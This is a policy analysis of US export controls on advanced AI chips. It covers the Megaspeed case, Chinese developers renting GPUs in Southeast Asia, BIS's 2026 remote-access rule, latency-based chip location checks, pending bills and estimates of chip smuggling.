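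One officer cannot regularly inspect data centres in Johor, Bangkok and Jakarta, let alone compare thousands of serial numbers. But BIS found Megaspeed, and blacklisted it 18 months after asking Nvidia for its records. A larger staff might have shortened the delay, though it would not have helped much if officials were holding the case up. Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

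The administration says its enforcement is strong. In their joint statement, Commerce and the Department of Justice claim an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. This is unlikely to refer to total penalties, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The departments may have compared average penalties or selected years, but they did not explain the figure.

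### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

A Chinese developer that wants chips in Malaysia usually signs a contract through a subsidiary outside China, as Alibaba did through Apex in Singapore. The neocloud buys the servers and leases a place to put them. The developer's engineers then log in from China, upload their data and software, and run the machines much as they would on site.

Large datasets can be slow to send, so some companies carry them on hard drives. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes each, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The engineers had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take home the trained model, which is a much smaller file.

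That November, the same newspaper reported that Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, had sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat already had a customer for them, the Shanghai company INF Tech. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips. Shipping them to Shanghai would have required a licence, but INF Tech could use them in Indonesia. Megaspeed's business with Alibaba followed a similar pattern on a larger scale.

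BIS's 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover cloud computing made this generally lawful. BIS took the same view of software that customers use on someone else's server without downloading the code, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

### What the remote-access rule changes

The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, before public comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

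BIS still does not regulate the rental of chips, only their supply to the data centres that rent them out. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement also covers a later change of use. If a neocloud buys chips for a Japanese bank and then reassigns them to a large Chinese customer, it may need a licence even though the machines have not moved. Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement.

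The requirement applies only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customers, so it might not cover those who hide their Chinese ownership. Nvidia accepted Megaspeed because its registered owner was not Chinese, and a neocloud could make the same mistake about a customer. A Chinese developer might rent through a Singapore company with a local director and no visible Chinese shareholder. The neocloud would then have to find out who controls that company, which is difficult even for a large firm with lawyers, and it would lose business if it looked too closely.

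Existing operators that miss the February deadline for a licence "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but much less so for Megaspeed, which is already on the Entity List and stopped receiving advanced chips in 2025.

The effect on Chinese developers depends on how much computing power they need in one place. The threshold equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of late 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 hours. The H800 calculates as fast as the H200, so 760 H200s could do the same job in about five months. Judging by its published size and training data, Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2025, needed slightly less computation. A company like Moonshot could therefore still train a model of that class abroad without its landlord needing a licence under this part of the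 rule, provided the landlord had no other large Chinese customers.

But developers also need chips for failed experiments and for serving users, and newer models usually take more computing power. Several months is a long time for one training run in this industry. The rule would probably hurt an ambitious company much more than one content to adapt existing models.

Developers could try to split their work among several data centres. BIS counts sites together if they are networked to work as one, so this would be legally safest if the sites were not linked that way. Unlinked sites are poor at training a single large model but good for answering users' questions, which doesn't require all the chips to work together.

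The rule also abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that trains a model abroad, whether or not it has a licence for the chips, will not need a licence under that category to bring the model to China.

Congress could go further by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access, so that it no longer has to regulate the service indirectly through the chips. Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would do this. The policy would then be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to dismiss as outside its powers. The table shows the status of this bill and the other measures in early December 2026.

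| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | Licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies computing power above the threshold | In force since 19 November; open for comments until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power for BIS to control remote access | Passed the House; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Location verification for advanced chips | Before Congress; a candidate for the annual defence bill in mid-November |
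| Foster's planned bill | A licence to operate an advanced GPU, checked before it can connect | Foster intends to introduce it in 2027 |

### How an electronic location check works

Timing a computer's response is a better check on its location than relying on software to report it, because a smuggler could falsify the report. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the computer can be.

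Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a GPU that is supposed to be in Johor. The GPU signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server sending the number, the signal can have travelled at most 500 kilometres each way through fibre. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

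The method can show that a chip is near a trusted server, but a slow reply is harder to interpret because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. One slow reply therefore cannot show that the chip is in China. Several servers in different places would give a better estimate of its location.

A location check based on response time can easily distinguish Johor from China, but Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A check there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China by distance alone, and ordinary network equipment can use up that much time, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

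A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. This is the main limit in a case like Megaspeed's, where the early suspicions concerned servers in boxes. Regular checks would still reveal that a machine had stopped responding, and an inspector could ask to see it. They would also give an honest company a good way to show that its chips had not moved. But the supplier has nothing to compare if a buyer never installs the software, and a chip in a Chinese military laboratory is unlikely to be connected to the internet.

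Someone could also steal a chip's secret key and use another device near Singapore to respond in its place. That would take much more skill than copying a sticker, and doing it for tens of thousands of chips would be harder still.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats location verification as a leading proposal for improving enforcement and examines its cost and whether it would work. A successful demonstration on a few machines with cooperative owners is weaker evidence that the checks would work on millions of chips whose owners may want to defeat them.

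### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. Exporters would have to build location verification into their chips before shipping them abroad. As introduced, the bill would also require exporters to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that someone had moved a chip or tampered with it. Under that duty, Nvidia would have had a deadline for telling Commerce about Megaspeed's boxes, and a written report would show when it did so, without anyone needing to ask Jensen Huang.

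The bill is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. A company could comply through facility inspections, written attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Only the signals involve an electronic check. Attestations would add little, since Singapore's police were already investigating false declarations. The draft also leaves out consumer hardware and does not require a remote off switch for chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

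In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted differently in private technical discussions. He said they never put anything in writing, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

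Foster wants the bill to pass, and he is describing conversations that no document confirms. But he has designed chips himself, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the technical point. He had said earlier that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

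Nvidia's later conduct also supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can indicate which country they are in. At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool combines data from the servers with the delay in their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

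The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 6 million chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia also decides who must use the tool and can change that decision, which it could not do if a law set the requirement.

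Nvidia has a stronger objection to remote shutdown. Its security chief argued in August 2025 that a hidden means of disabling chips would give hackers and hostile governments a target. Foster's planned bill would raise this problem more directly than a location check does, because a GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. A failure in the licensing system could stop computers in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Foreign buyers may also prefer a supplier whose chips American officials cannot switch off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, which the company denied.

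### Other smuggling cases

The seventeen people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration are accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. Most of that value probably comes from the Supermicro case, because the other large cases announced in 2025 were much smaller.

In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged two people who ran a small company called ALX Solutions with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a supposed estate agency to buy chips and ship them through Malaysia and Thailand. In December prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

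These cases began with goods in the United States, where agents can search a warehouse and a court can order a bank to hand over records. Megaspeed's machines were in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its most important witnesses may be in China. The lack of charges against Megaspeed could therefore mean that it did nothing criminal, or that the evidence is harder to reach.

*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities under US trade restrictions obtained Nvidia chips. These buyers are easier to find than private companies, which don't have to publish their purchases, because Chinese public universities publish many of their tenders, and some name a GPU. A supplier may have broken the law by selling a university on the Entity List a chip that unlisted Chinese buyers could legally have bought. Confirming a violation would still require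 checking the chip model, the date and whether the university was already on the list.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It based the estimate on scattered public evidence of smuggling and allowed for undiscovered cases. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

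In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules on the H20. At that rate smugglers would have moved about $4 billion worth in a year. The newspaper used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. These sources are better evidence for particular sales, but black-market sellers may exaggerate their stock, and one server can appear in several offers.

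Culper's figure of more than $43 billion is over ten times as high. It covers a later period, when smuggling may have increased and chips cost more, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Culper's total may also include chips that Chinese companies rented lawfully, whereas the Financial Times counted chips that had physically arrived.

The Megaspeed case could change the lower estimates considerably. The company imported 136,000 GPUs, almost as many as the middle estimate for all of 2024, though its imports continued into 2025. If investigators find nearly all of the GPUs in Southeast Asia, the lower estimates will look more reasonable. If tens of thousands are missing, a single company could account for a large share of the trade, and researchers would have to ask how many similar companies they had overlooked.

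### The case for stronger enforcement

Supporters of stricter enforcement can point out that the government has made little effort so far. BIS's budget is tiny compared with the trade it supervises. Megaspeed was also easy to notice, because it was a dormant games business that suddenly imported billions of dollars of AI servers. The New York Times traced much of its buying with commercial trade data. BIS could find the next such company much sooner if it had a few more analysts using the same data and officers in Malaysia to follow up.

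Better information from insiders might help even more. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed giving people a share of the resulting fine if they report chip smuggling. A warehouse worker who has seen someone move labels between servers knows more than a visiting inspector, and a share of a $100 million fine would give that worker a strong reason to report it.

The Megaspeed case also shows the limits of enforcement alone. Alibaba could rent most of the computing power it wanted without breaking a rule, so more inspectors could not have stopped that before November 2026. The government also suspected Megaspeed for about two years before blacklisting it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its security concerns. BIS could have sent Nvidia a letter about them with its existing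 staff. More money for enforcement would be most useful if Congress also set deadlines for such decisions and made officials explain delays.

Stricter checks also burden lawful companies. A Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for its next servers, and may lose business to an American competitor that doesn't need one. If BIS takes months to answer applications, much of the burden of enforcement will fall on lawful buyers.

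### The case that leaky controls still slow China

Export controls can be useful even if some chips get through. Smuggled servers reportedly cost about 80 per cent more in China than in the United States, so a Chinese company with the same budget gets little more than half as many. It also lacks access to the manufacturer's repairs and cannot plan a large cluster around deliveries that may never arrive.

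The totals support this view. Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. By Somala and Bye's estimates, the 240,000 chips attributed to Alice Huang's network would equal little more than 1 per cent of Nvidia's output for 2026, even if they were all H100s and all in China. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies had far more computing power for research, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

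But national totals can be misleading, because smuggled and rented chips go to the companies that will pay most for them. Even if these chips are a small share of Nvidia's production, they can be enough for several leading laboratories. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and Megaspeed imported more than sixty times that number of GPUs.

Huawei's weakness is also better evidence for the controls on chipmaking machines and advanced memory than for the limits on finished chips. Those controls could remain even if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell finished chips to China. Whether the limits on finished chips matter depends on how much more Chinese laboratories would have achieved with unrestricted purchases, and Lin's complaint is better evidence of that than Huawei's output.

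### The case that controls help Chinese competitors

Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls give Huawei a large market. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge that spring when Washington restricted the H20. Money that Chinese companies would have spent on Nvidia's chips can now fund Huawei's next design.

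Software may matter more than the money. Engineers who can buy Nvidia's chips write programs for CUDA, and each program gives them a reason to buy Nvidia again. If they can't get the chips, they have to make Huawei's software work. They find its faults and train their successors on it, and eventually Huawei can sell its chips and software together to customers in other countries. Lifting the controls ten years later would not undo that.

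Huawei has no chips to spare, which weakens this argument, and extra orders do not quickly give it more memory or manufacturing capacity. Beijing was also promoting Chinese chips long before the 2022 controls, and it held back H200 imports in 2026 after Washington had approved them. Nvidia's absence from China is therefore partly the result of Chinese policy, which looser American rules would not reverse.

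The lost sales have not visibly held Nvidia back. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and licensed Hopper products for China made up only about 2 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can find other buyers for most of the chips it cannot sell to China. That could change if AI spending falls or Huawei's production improves, and the damage Jensen Huang warns about would be much easier to see. Nvidia no longer argues against limits in principle. In November 2026 it said it would support the government and Congress in setting the types and quantities of chips that companies may export to sensitive countries, according to Radar Digital.
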